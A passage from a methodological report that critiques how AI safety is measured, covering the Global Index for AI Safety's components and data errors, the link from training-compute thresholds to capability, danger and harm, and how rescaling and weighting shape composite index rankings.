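An analyst can apply Veenhoven's critique to a metric one component at a time. The analyst supposes that the component increases while harm from AI does not fall, and asks whether the increase would still count as success.

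Suppose a country raises the number of AI models it tests each year from 20 to 40, and AI systems injure 100 people both before and after. If the aim is to prevent injuries, the extra tests have achieved nothing, so the number of tests is not an end. A component that by definition cannot increase while harm stays the same, such as injuries prevented, is the outcome or close to it. Other components may be worth increasing even if harm stays the same, as when someone values research papers for the knowledge in them. The papers are then an end of science rather than safety, and belong in an index of science.

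"Did not fall" has to mean "was no lower than it would otherwise have been", because a count can stay steady despite an improvement if use is growing.

Components that fail the test for ends are either means or background conditions. A component is a means if someone provides it in order to reduce harm from AI, and a condition if not. Safety institutes are means because governments set them up for that purpose. National income is a condition because people earn it for other reasons.

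The analyst then writes down how each of the means is supposed to reduce harm and looks for evidence on the weakest step. A law, for instance, must apply to the dangerous systems, companies must obey it, and obeying it must make a difference. The analyst also checks whether the causation might run the other way. Legislatures often act after a scandal, so the countries with the most AI laws could be those that have suffered the most harm.

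### The twelve dimensions of the Global Index for AI Safety

The *Global Index for AI Safety* gives each of 40 countries a score out of 100. In the February 2025 edition, the United States came first with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6 and China with 72.7. Peru came last with 15.8.

The safety index grew out of a broader project on AI governance by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and related institutes in Beijing. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024) published the parent framework as *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024*. They released a new edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, in July 2025, five months after the safety index.

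The safety index has six pillars, which its makers divide into 12 dimensions. The table applies the procedure to each dimension, with less harm or less risk of harm from AI as the outcome.

| Dimension | What raises a country's score | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cybersecurity status | A high score in the Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency | Condition |
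| 2. AI safety incidents | Fewer incidents in the OECD's monitor | Nearest to an end |
| 3. National AI safety institutions | An institute, network, laboratory or consortium | Means |
| 4. Laws and regulations | National laws listed as relating to AI safety | Means |
| 5. Technical and policy frameworks | Official guides, assessment methods and testing tools | Means |
| 6. Publications | Papers on AI safety in a computer science database | Means |
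| 7. Patents | Patents that match keywords such as "AI safety" | Means |
| 8. Government engagement | Signatures on declarations and attendance at meetings | Means |
| 9. Industry engagement | The same, for companies | Means |
| 10. Academic and civil society engagement | The same, for researchers and campaigners | Means |
| 11. Government planning for existential risk | A national strategy (no country has one) | Means |
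| 12. Industry planning for existential risk | A 2024 company grade from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group | Means |

Only the incident dimension resembles an outcome, and it has all the weaknesses of news counts. The index converts the monitor's raw data into percentile scores, and its documentation describes no adjustment for the number of AI users or the amount of press coverage.

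Cybersecurity status is the hardest dimension to classify. Good cybersecurity can prevent some harm from AI, such as the theft of a model's weights, and a government that improved it for that reason would be using it as a means. But most countries protect their networks for reasons unrelated to AI. The Global Cybersecurity Index is itself a composite, based largely on whether countries have laws, agencies and training programmes, so its score reflects preparations more than successful defence.

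The publication dimension measures an output that can be far removed from any reduction in harm. It counts papers with the help of keywords and a language model, DeepSeek-R1. China produced 28.8 per cent of the papers from the 40 countries and the United States 28.1 per cent, while Singapore had the highest share of safety papers among its own AI publications, at 9.1 per cent. None of these figures shows whether any developer used the results. A paper in the "Jailbreak & Exploit" category, which covers ways of getting round a model's safeguards, may help developers fix a fault but may also help others exploit it first.

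More patents are not clearly better either. A patent may reward the inventor of a useful safeguard, but it also lets the owner stop competitors from using it. If the safeguard would prevent more harm when every developer adopted it, the patent could raise the country's score while delaying that benefit.

The three engagement dimensions draw on ten international activities. These include the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, two agreements on military AI, and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023. A signature may lead a government to change its policy, or it may record a policy it already had. In either case, many steps separate a signature from fewer injuries, and the index includes no data on whether countries kept their promises.

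The last pillar concerns existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale. Government strategy accounts for 60 per cent of the pillar's score, and the index marks this as absent in all 40 countries. The other 40 per cent comes from the grades of six developers, four in the United States, one in the United Kingdom and one in China. The highest of these grades was a D+, which is still the highest for existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

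The remaining 37 countries have no graded company. If that means they receive no points, a country scores higher by hosting a developer with a poor safety strategy than by hosting none. The component would then be worse than a weak proxy, because it would reward countries for hosting the source of the risk.

### Doubtful entries

Sorting the dimensions assumes that the data under each heading match the heading, and in this index several do not.

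Argentina ranks 13th, with 27.9 points. The index records no participation by Argentina in any of the ten international activities and lists no Argentine law or framework on AI safety. It does list one institution, the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which Argentina set up in 2024 to apply AI to police work. The government notice cited as evidence concerns new tools against cybercrime.

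A unit that uses AI to catch criminals does quite different work from one that tests AI for danger. The two may have been confused because the Spanish word *seguridad* means both "safety" and "security". The crime-fighting unit could even add to the harm that an AI safety index ought to reflect, if its software led the police to arrest the wrong people.

The police unit's effect on Argentina's score is hard to measure exactly, but a comparison with Denmark gives a rough idea. Denmark has no entries in the lists of institutions, laws, frameworks and international activities, and ranks 37th with 19.1 points. Argentina's only entry in those lists is the police unit, and it scores 8.8 points more. The unit may not account for the whole gap, because the countries also differ in research, cybersecurity and recorded incidents. Switzerland has five of the ten international activities but no listed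 institution, and ranks 17th, one point below Argentina.

The index credits nine countries with a national institution, and eight of them hold the top eight places. These countries also tend to publish a lot and attend many meetings, so the institutions are not the only reason they rank high. But a mistake in this dimension could move a country a long way in the ranking.

The entries under law are equally doubtful. The US entry is S.754, a 2015 Senate bill on how companies share information about cyberattacks. Congress enacted its provisions that December, nearly seven years before ChatGPT was released. The index lists a law or bill for 14 countries, and none of the titles it gives mentions AI. Most of the entries concern cybersecurity or online content, and six are bills, some of which later became law. By the index's own account, most of the laws focus on cybersecurity and information security,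 and laws aimed specifically at AI safety are scarce.

The list omits the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in 13 of the 40 countries. The list may have been meant to cover only national laws, but a reader would conclude from it that France and the Netherlands have no law on AI safety, when both are subject to one of the most detailed in the world.

Some of the faults are inconsistencies between parts of the index. The main text includes New Zealand among nine countries that have both a law and a framework, but the appendix lists no law for New Zealand. The appendix also lists both a law and a framework for Singapore, which the main text leaves out. The index counts Google DeepMind as a British company when it borrows the grades for existential safety, but it gives the United Kingdom no credit for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, which Google signed.

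These errors are separate from the problem that Veenhoven identified. Even if better research corrected every entry, the index would still add together means, conditions and one rough measure of harm. An index made up only of outcomes could also be full of mistakes, so an analyst has to check both whether each component is a means, a condition or an end and whether the entries are accurate.

### The claim of readiness

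The index's makers describe its subject as "AI safety readiness", meaning a country's capabilities, current status and preparedness. They do not claim to measure how safe a country is. They write that the assessment "does not seek to categorize countries as either paragons or laggards" and is meant to help countries recognise their circumstances and deficiencies and learn from one another.

This disclaimer deserves some weight, because validity depends on how a score is used. Someone who cites the US score of 76.0 as proof that Americans are safer from AI than Peruvians is claiming something the makers did not. But the makers also published a chart that ranks 40 countries to one decimal place, with only one point between 13th and 17th place. Readers of a ranking are likely to look for the best and worst countries, whatever the introduction says. The description of the laws pillar also goes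 beyond the evidence. The pillar is meant to evaluate the "completeness and effectiveness" of a country's laws and policies, but the stated method is a survey of public information, and the appendix only lists what exists.

The incident count looks out of place in a measure of readiness. Institutions, laws and research could all plausibly make a country more prepared, while past harm is something that preparation is meant to reduce. However, the index uses the count to measure the challenges a country faces, so a low score indicates more "governance pressure". On this reading, the count is closer to a background condition than to an outcome.

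Adding it to the rest then raises the problem of fit that Veenhoven described. Suppose two hypothetical countries each have one score for institutions and one for incidents, where a high incident score means few incidents. Country X scores 80 for institutions and 20 for incidents, and country Y scores 20 and 80, so both average 50. X has strong institutions and a serious problem, and an analyst would want to know whether the institutions are strong enough to deal with it. Y has weak institutions but may not yet need better ones. The average hides this difference, which the separate scores show clearly.

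The index serves its stated purpose better when readers ignore the total. A Swiss official can learn from the lists that Switzerland has no national safety institute and no listed law or framework, and that it has joined five of the ten international activities. The official can then decide which of these gaps matter, but could not do so from a rank of 17th.

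## Tracing training compute to capability, danger and harm

A compute threshold has only one component, so the analyst needs to check how that component connects to harm. A regulator who treats a large training run as a warning assumes that the reported figure is close to the compute the developer used, that more compute makes a model more capable, that a more capable model is more dangerous, and that danger leads to harm. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. Capability here means what a model can do in tests, and danger means how much harm it would let someone do if nothing stopped them.

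### Estimating training compute

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate its training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, explains the method. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next one. Let N be the model's size, measured by its number of parameters (also called weights), and D the number of training tokens.

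For each token, the computer first runs forward through the model to make a prediction. Each parameter multiplies one number and adds the result to a running total, so this step takes about 2N operations. The computer then runs backward to find out how to reduce the error. At each layer it has to trace the error both to the layer's parameters and to the layer's inputs, and each of these takes about 2N operations. That makes 6N operations per token, and for the whole training run

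training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, and this computation grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues include such details and estimate 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7 per cent more. Both figures are well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, beyond which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities".

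Some models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, N includes only the active parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this design for DeepSeek-V3 and, in 2026, for DeepSeek-V4. According to DeepSeek, the larger V4 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

| Model | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6 × N × D |
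|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | More than 32 trillion | More than 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | More than 32 trillion | More than 9.4 × 10^24 |

An analyst who used all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro by mistake would get 3.1 × 10^26, about 33 times too much.

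Even with the correct figure, V4-Pro could be on either side of the EU threshold. "More than 32 trillion" tokens could mean 34 trillion, which would be just enough to reach 10^25. A 7 per cent correction, as for Llama, would also put the estimate over the threshold, although the right correction for this model may be larger or smaller. The estimate also leaves out the training that DeepSeek did after pre-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, describes additional modules that predict several tokens at once, and training these also adds to the total number of operations.

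The other way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues report that language model training usually achieves between 20 and 60 per cent of peak speed. An auditor who knew the number of chips and the length of the run, but not this percentage, could therefore only place the total between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.7 × 10^25 operations.

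For 23 models with enough published information for both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates' product. For example, estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25 would give 9.5 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. An error of this size can change the legal status of a model close to the threshold, though it hardly matters for a model at ten times the threshold.

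### Deciding which operations count

The choice of what to include in a compute count can matter much more than the choice of method. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so a count that left out the games would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the games, because the moves depended on the state of the program at the time and would have been of little use for training another program.

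Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used for experiments that a developer abandons and for generating text with other AI models, since developers can reuse that text. But the AI Act's recitals include the compute used to generate such synthetic data. It is also unclear how to count compute when models are combined. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and builds them into one mixture of experts, the total could be 10^26 FLOP if all ten are added together, or 10^25 if only the largest counts. Erben and colleagues prefer the second answer but admit that a developer could exploit it to hide compute.

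Final training runs also account for less than half of what developers spend on R&D compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, bases this finding on a comparison of spending by OpenAI and two Chinese developers with the compute of their released models. The rest of the spending includes experiments that teach a company how to train better models. Those lessons can make its next model more capable without adding to that model's training compute count.

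Training compute figures are increasingly unavailable to outsiders. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examines 62 AI systems released up to August 2026, 27 of them closed, so the public cannot download their weights. Training compute is missing for 19 of those 27, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. None of the other 35, which are open-weight, has a result on a widely used capability measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The measure estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute estimate and a METR result, so any correlation between the two depends on very few models.

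### Scaling laws

The main reason to expect more compute to produce a more capable model is a set of regularities called scaling laws. They concern a quantity called loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A model has a low loss if it gave a high probability to the tokens that actually came next. When researchers train models by the same recipe with increasing amounts of compute, loss falls along a smooth curve. A typical form is

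loss = E + A × C^(−b)

where C is compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and b are constants that researchers estimate from small models. As a constructed example, take a loss of 2.70 at 10^22 FLOP, of which 1.70 is irreducible, and let b be 0.05. The loss is then 2.49 at 10^24 and 2.33 at 10^26. Each hundredfold increase helps, but by less than the one before.

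This is good evidence about prediction, and developers rely on it when they plan expensive training runs, but it is weaker evidence about capability. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that loss means nothing until someone connects it to what a model can do in practice. A fall in loss from 2.49 to 2.33 does not show whether a model can now write a working computer virus. MIRI adds that scaling laws assume a fixed training method and fixed data quality, both of which are improving quickly. Its criticism carries some weight because MIRI favours strict compute limits. It proposes an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but says that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability requires.

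Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure capability more directly than loss does. Erben and colleagues conclude from earlier research that compute helps predict a model's average result over many tasks but does not reliably predict its result on a particular one. This is a problem for regulators, who usually worry about a few specific abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon.

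### Hooker's criticism in 2024

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support a fixed threshold. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Larger models produced more toxic text and leaked more private information from their training data, but these problems had also appeared in models far below either threshold. At the time, no released model had reached 10^26 and only a handful had reached 10^25, so she concluded that the thresholds reflected a belief about future models. A year later, Erben and colleagues worried instead that the EU's threshold would soon cover more models than officials could examine.

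Hooker's best-known evidence was that small models often beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of large models scored below the best small one.

These comparisons are based on size, but training compute depends on both size and the amount of training text. By the formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22.5 times as much text as a 180-billion-parameter model uses the same compute. Some of the small models were trained on far more text than the older large ones, so the gap in compute was narrower than the gap in parameters. The examples show that a threshold based on size would work badly, but they are weaker evidence against one based on compute.

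She attributed the trend to developers removing duplicated and low-quality text from their data and finding better ways to train models after the initial stage. Both changes gave more capability for the same compute. She recommended thresholds that move with the distribution of models released each year, and an index of several measures instead of compute alone. The components of such an index would need the same checks as those of any other composite.

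### The share of capability that compute explains

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, put numbers on the dispute. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted a regression that, in simplified form, is

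log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. If a model scored 50 per cent, we would therefore expect one with ten times the compute, from the same developer and period, to score about 69 per cent.

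Compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores across the 809 models. The company that built the model explained at least another 14 per cent, and general progress over time only a few per cent. Much of the rest was specific to individual models. Mertens and colleagues also used the regression to convert these other influences into equivalent amounts of compute. General progress between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect on scores as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Among models from the ten main developers, after adjusting for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

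If training efficiency differs by a factor of 41, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could score the same as one trained with 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU would presume that only the second has high-impact capabilities, because its threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, meaning among the best models of the time. The earlier figure of 32 per cent is compute's share of the differences among hundreds of models, whereas this higher one comes from dividing the estimated score of a single leading model into parts due to compute, period, developer and the model itself. Compute's part was 77 per cent for the leading model of the first period, from Meta, and 88 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last. These figures do not mean that a regulator could rank today's leading models by compute and be right 88 per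 cent of the time.

Compute mattered most at the frontier partly because it had grown so much there, by a factor of nearly 5,000 between the two models. Next to a difference that large, a factor of 7.5 or even 41 from other causes matters less. But if a regulator compares two new models trained with 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, their compute differs only twofold, and the other causes could easily outweigh that difference.

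The results also rely mainly on one test, although a second analysis using a mathematics benchmark found broadly similar results. Few models trained heavily in step-by-step reasoning had appeared by March 2025. The researchers calculated compute with the 6 × N × D formula, which requires published or estimated values of N and D, so the most secretive developers may be underrepresented.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated how high a score a developer can reach with a given amount of compute, which is more relevant to a safety threshold than the average score. It fitted a line that 98 per cent of models should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, this ceiling was about 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on difficult mathematics problems.

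The researchers tested the method by estimating the line from one group of models and applying it to models released in the following months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. In mathematics, the ceiling kept rising, so newer models scored above the line more often than intended. Low compute therefore put a fairly stable limit on what open models could do for some abilities, but not for mathematics, and the researchers warn that a new kind of model could raise any of the ceilings.

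The stability is less impressive because a flat line that ignored compute also did fairly well in the same study. It missed its target by 3.6 percentage points on average, while the compute-based line missed by 2.2. On a fuller measure that also reflects how far each prediction was from the actual score, using compute reduced the error by about 21 per cent.

### How the link has loosened

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability. MIRI cites an estimate that the amount needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in one year would take 3.3 × 10^24 the next and 1.1 × 10^24 the year after. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found is equivalent to roughly 3.5-fold a year, so two different methods give similar answers. The change was greater for small models. Among the main developers, the least compute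 used to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold over the period.

A regulator could correct for this change by lowering the threshold on a schedule. An essay by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind argues that this would not be enough, because developers now get capability from stages of work that did not matter much when legislators designed the thresholds. Pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text, used to account for 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute. Today, a model's abilities also depend heavily on what the developer does afterwards.

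One such method is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. A regulator who counts only the compute used to train the student leaves out the teacher's training, which the student depends on. But a developer can use one teacher for many students, so including the teacher's compute would count the same operations each time.

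Reinforcement learning has had a larger effect. The developer gives a model problems, rewards it for good answers and adjusts its parameters to make such answers more likely. Training on mathematics and programming problems in this way teaches a model to work in steps. The essay's example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on a demanding mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent with reinforcement learning that used only about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

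The same essay compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. Training o1-high probably took less than 10 per cent more compute, but it scored 77 per cent on a test of advanced science questions, compared with 48 for GPT-4o, and 95 per cent on difficult mathematics, compared with 50. However, OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and o1-high also uses far more compute on each answer, so some of the gain came from how the model runs and not from its training.

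The compute a model uses when it runs, called inference compute, can change its performance even though its training compute is fixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites gains from extra inference compute in programming, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. It recommends plotting success against the amount of compute that testers allow. If success is still rising at the largest amount tested, the result is only a lower limit on what the model can do. Suppose a model solves 20 per cent of hacking tasks with a limit of 100,000 tokens per task and 60 per cent with a limit of 10 million. The same training compute figure then corresponds to at least two levels of capability. Tools such as a web browser or a place to run code can widen the gap.

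Erben and colleagues conclude from such developments that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but not that it has broken down. They infer the weakening from changes in training and a few striking models, and do not report a correlation coefficient for earlier and later years. In 2025 they saw no sign that developers could keep improving old models with hardly any extra compute, which would make thresholds useless. They still considered compute the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before its release.

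OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest example of a more capable model that used less compute. Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if that pattern had continued. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, yet did better on many useful tasks, including programming.

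Epoch AI uses illustrative costs to explain why GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Suppose a developer spends 200 million dollars on pre-training and 2 million on later training. With the new reasoning methods, the same 2 million might give equal performance after only 20 million dollars of pre-training, so the total would fall from 202 million to 22 million. The tenfold reduction in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, so the comparison between them is also an estimate, and it covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

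Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary. Once later training uses as much compute as pre-training, a developer can no longer expand it tenfold without greatly increasing the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. If that is right, GPT-5 was an exception that arose while a new training method still used little compute and could be scaled up. But regulators apply thresholds to individual models, and GPT-5 was one of the most capable models in the world when it was released.

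### From capability to danger

A model adds danger only to the extent that people can do more harm with it than with a search engine, a textbook or an older model. Researchers call this difference uplift. A model may answer biology questions well without providing any uplift. The most direct way to measure uplift is an experiment in which some people have the model and others do not.

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomised trial of this kind with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet, a measured uplift of minus 1.4 percentage points. The models did well on biology tests, but access to them did not increase the share of novices who finished the laboratory work.

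The result offers only limited reassurance. The percentages correspond to about four successes in a group of 77 and five in a group of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift runs from minus 9 to plus 6 percentage points. If AI had doubled the success rate to about 13 per cent, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The participants used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have surpassed. They were also novices, and trained biologists might gain more from the same advice because they have the practical skill to use it. The trial did not vary training compute, so it cannot show whether a model trained with ten times as much would give more help.

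There is more reason to expect capability to matter in cybersecurity than in laboratory work. A novice in a laboratory has to carry out a model's advice by hand, and may contaminate a sample or misread a result. An AI agent can itself write an attack, run it, read the error message and try again, so a test on a simulated network includes many of the steps of a real attack.

The inference study makes the same point about testing, citing 2026 research on cybersecurity tasks in which the differences between leading models often became clearer when testers allowed more compute. A test that allows little compute could therefore make a dangerous model look much like a safe one, even though an attacker would need only money to make extra attempts.

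Cybersecurity capabilities spread quickly to open-weight models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its safeguards, so a capability that a developer controls when it first appears may be out of anyone's control less than a year later.

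Even these tests leave out part of a real attack, because a simulated network may have no one monitoring it and testers usually choose a target they know to be vulnerable. A model trained with a given amount of compute can also be very dangerous in one field and pose little danger in another, and no single compute threshold can reflect that difference.

### From danger to harm

Whether a dangerous capability causes harm depends on who can use it and what obstacles they face. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, released with two levels of safeguards. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and running a separate program that blocks them. Both versions have the same training compute, so any rule based on compute alone must treat them alike, even though their safeguards differ.

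Suppose two versions of a model have the same training compute but different safeguards, and people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse each one. If the stricter safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts and the looser ones stop 50 per cent, then 50 attempts succeed with the stricter version and 500 with the looser one, which results in ten times the harm.

The version with weaker safeguards can also cause less harm than the stricter one if the developer gives it only to vetted customers. Those customers might make 20 attempts a year instead of 1,000, and 10 of the 20 would succeed. An analyst therefore needs to know who has access as well as how strong the safeguards are, and training compute measures neither.

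A model can also become less dangerous without changing, because defences outside the developer's control can improve. Erben and colleagues observe that a capability may become less risky as society adapts, for instance when other AI models help to defend against it. A bank that repairs a weakness in its software is safer from every model that could have exploited it, regardless of how much compute was used to train each one.

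Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults about actual harm in June and September 2026, after the release of Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.1. The polls found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This is a useful but limited check on the assumption that a more capable model soon leads to more victims. Three months is a short time, a small increase could fall within the sampling error, and a survey of individuals will mostly miss attacks on companies. People may also not know that someone has stolen their data. Better defences may have hidden a rise in attacks, since nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without Fable 5.

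### What a compute figure can indicate

Suppose a regulator knows only that a new model's developer reports 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer followed a clear rule about what to include, the count is probably right to within a factor of two. The regulator can then safely conclude that the model is above 10^25 and that the developer could afford an expensive training run, but not that the model is above 3 × 10^25.

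The compute figure also makes it more likely that the model is among the more capable ones of its time, though it does not show how the model compares with a rival at 2 × 10^25. A low figure is weaker evidence of limited ability than it once was. It makes strong performance less likely in fields where the best performance achievable with a given amount of compute has been stable, but distillation or reinforcement learning may have added abilities that the figure hardly reflects. To assess danger, the regulator needs tests of specific abilities, with realistic tools and enough inference compute. To assess harm, it needs information about users, safeguards and outside defences.

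Uncertainty accumulates at each stage between reported compute and harm. If each stage depends linearly on only the one before it, the correlation between the first stage and the last is the product of the correlations in between. With illustrative correlations of 0.9 between reported and actual compute, 0.7 between compute and capability, 0.5 between capability and danger, and 0.4 between danger and harm, the correlation between reported compute and harm is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.126. Reported compute would then explain less than 2 per cent of the variation in harm (0.126 squared). An official could therefore have good evidence for the first two links and still learn almost nothing about harm from reported compute.

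In real data, the number of users could inflate the correlation between training compute and harm, since companies that can pay for the largest training runs also tend to have the most users. An analyst who found that high-compute models caused more harm would have to adjust for the number of users before attributing the difference to compute. Compute may still serve as a first filter for choosing which models to test, since it only has to improve the odds of finding the capable ones.

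## Checking what weighting and adding do to a score

A compute threshold uses one figure, but a composite index combines several. The main choices in building an index are how to rescale the components, how much weight to give each and how to add them up. These choices can change which country ranks first even when all the data are accurate. The OECD handbook covers them and recommends testing how much the ranking depends on them.

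Consider a constructed index of AI safety with three equally weighted components, each scored from 0 to 100.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Resources (yearly safety budget) | 90 ($90 million) | 40 ($40 million) |
| Institutions (items on a ten-item checklist) | 80 (8 items) | 50 (5 items) |
| Safety outcome (injuries per million AI users) | 30 (7 injuries) | 90 (1 injury) |
| Average | 66.7 | 60.0 |

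A ranks first, although its users are seven times as likely to suffer an injury as B's.

### Rescaling

The scores in the example come from the most common method of rescaling, called min-max:

score = 100 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Here the budget scale runs from 0 to 100 million dollars and the injury scale from 0 to 10 per million users. Because more injuries are worse, the builder subtracts the rescaled injury figure from 100.

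Index builders often take a scale's minimum and maximum from the data, so one extreme country can affect every other country's score. Suppose a third country has a safety budget of 500 million dollars, which becomes the new maximum. A's score for resources falls from 90 to 18, and B's falls from 40 to 8. Their averages are now 42.7 and 49.3, which puts B ahead of A, although nothing has changed in either country.

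Min-max scaling can also exaggerate small differences. If every country has between 95 and 97 per cent of its population online, the lowest gets 0 and the highest gets 100.

Another method, standardisation, subtracts the average from each value and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values are spread. Every component then has the same spread, but extreme values still have a large effect. Converting values to ranks solves that problem but discards the size of the gaps between them. A and B would be in the same order on the outcome whether A had 7 injuries per million users or 1.1.

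### Weights as rates of exchange

Most builders then take a weighted arithmetic mean. If x1, x2 and so on are a country's rescaled scores, and the weights w1, w2 and so on add up to 1, the formula is

arithmetic mean = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + ... + wk × xk

where k is the number of components. Equal weights are the usual choice, but they are still a judgement about what matters. They can also be less equal than they look. In the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, each of the four groups of indicators counts for a quarter of the total. Puerta Pereira lists eleven indicators under human capital and labour policy but only two entries under regulation and ethics, so an entry in the smaller group counts about five times as much.

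In an arithmetic mean, a component's weight determines how much of it can make up for a change in another component, though people usually think of the weight as the component's importance. In the constructed index, one point for resources represents a million dollars, and one point for the outcome represents 0.1 injuries per million users, or 5 injuries in a country with 50 million users. Since the two components have equal weights, an extra million dollars in the budget makes up for 5 more injuries, or 200,000 dollars for each.

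The builders probably never meant to put a price on an injury, and the price depends on how they rescaled the data. With a maximum budget of 500 million dollars, the price would be a million dollars per injury. The Joint Research Centre makes the same calculation for its imaginary people A and B, and finds that a point of health is worth 1,000 euros of income. It notes that such trade-offs are hard to see in a published index, even when the weights are public.

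The weights also determine which country leads. A stays ahead if the outcome has a weight below 40 per cent, and B leads if it has more, assuming resources and institutions share the remaining weight equally.

### Compensation between components

Suppose A raises its safety budget to $100 million while injuries rise from 7 to 7.5 per million users. Its resource score rises to 100 and its outcome score falls to 25. The arithmetic mean rises from 66.7 to 68.3, even though the injury rate has gone up. Statisticians call it compensation when a gain on one component makes up for a loss on another.

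The weighted geometric mean allows less of it. The builder raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

geometric mean = x1^w1 × x2^w2 × ... × xk^wk

With three equal weights, this is the cube root of the product of the scores.

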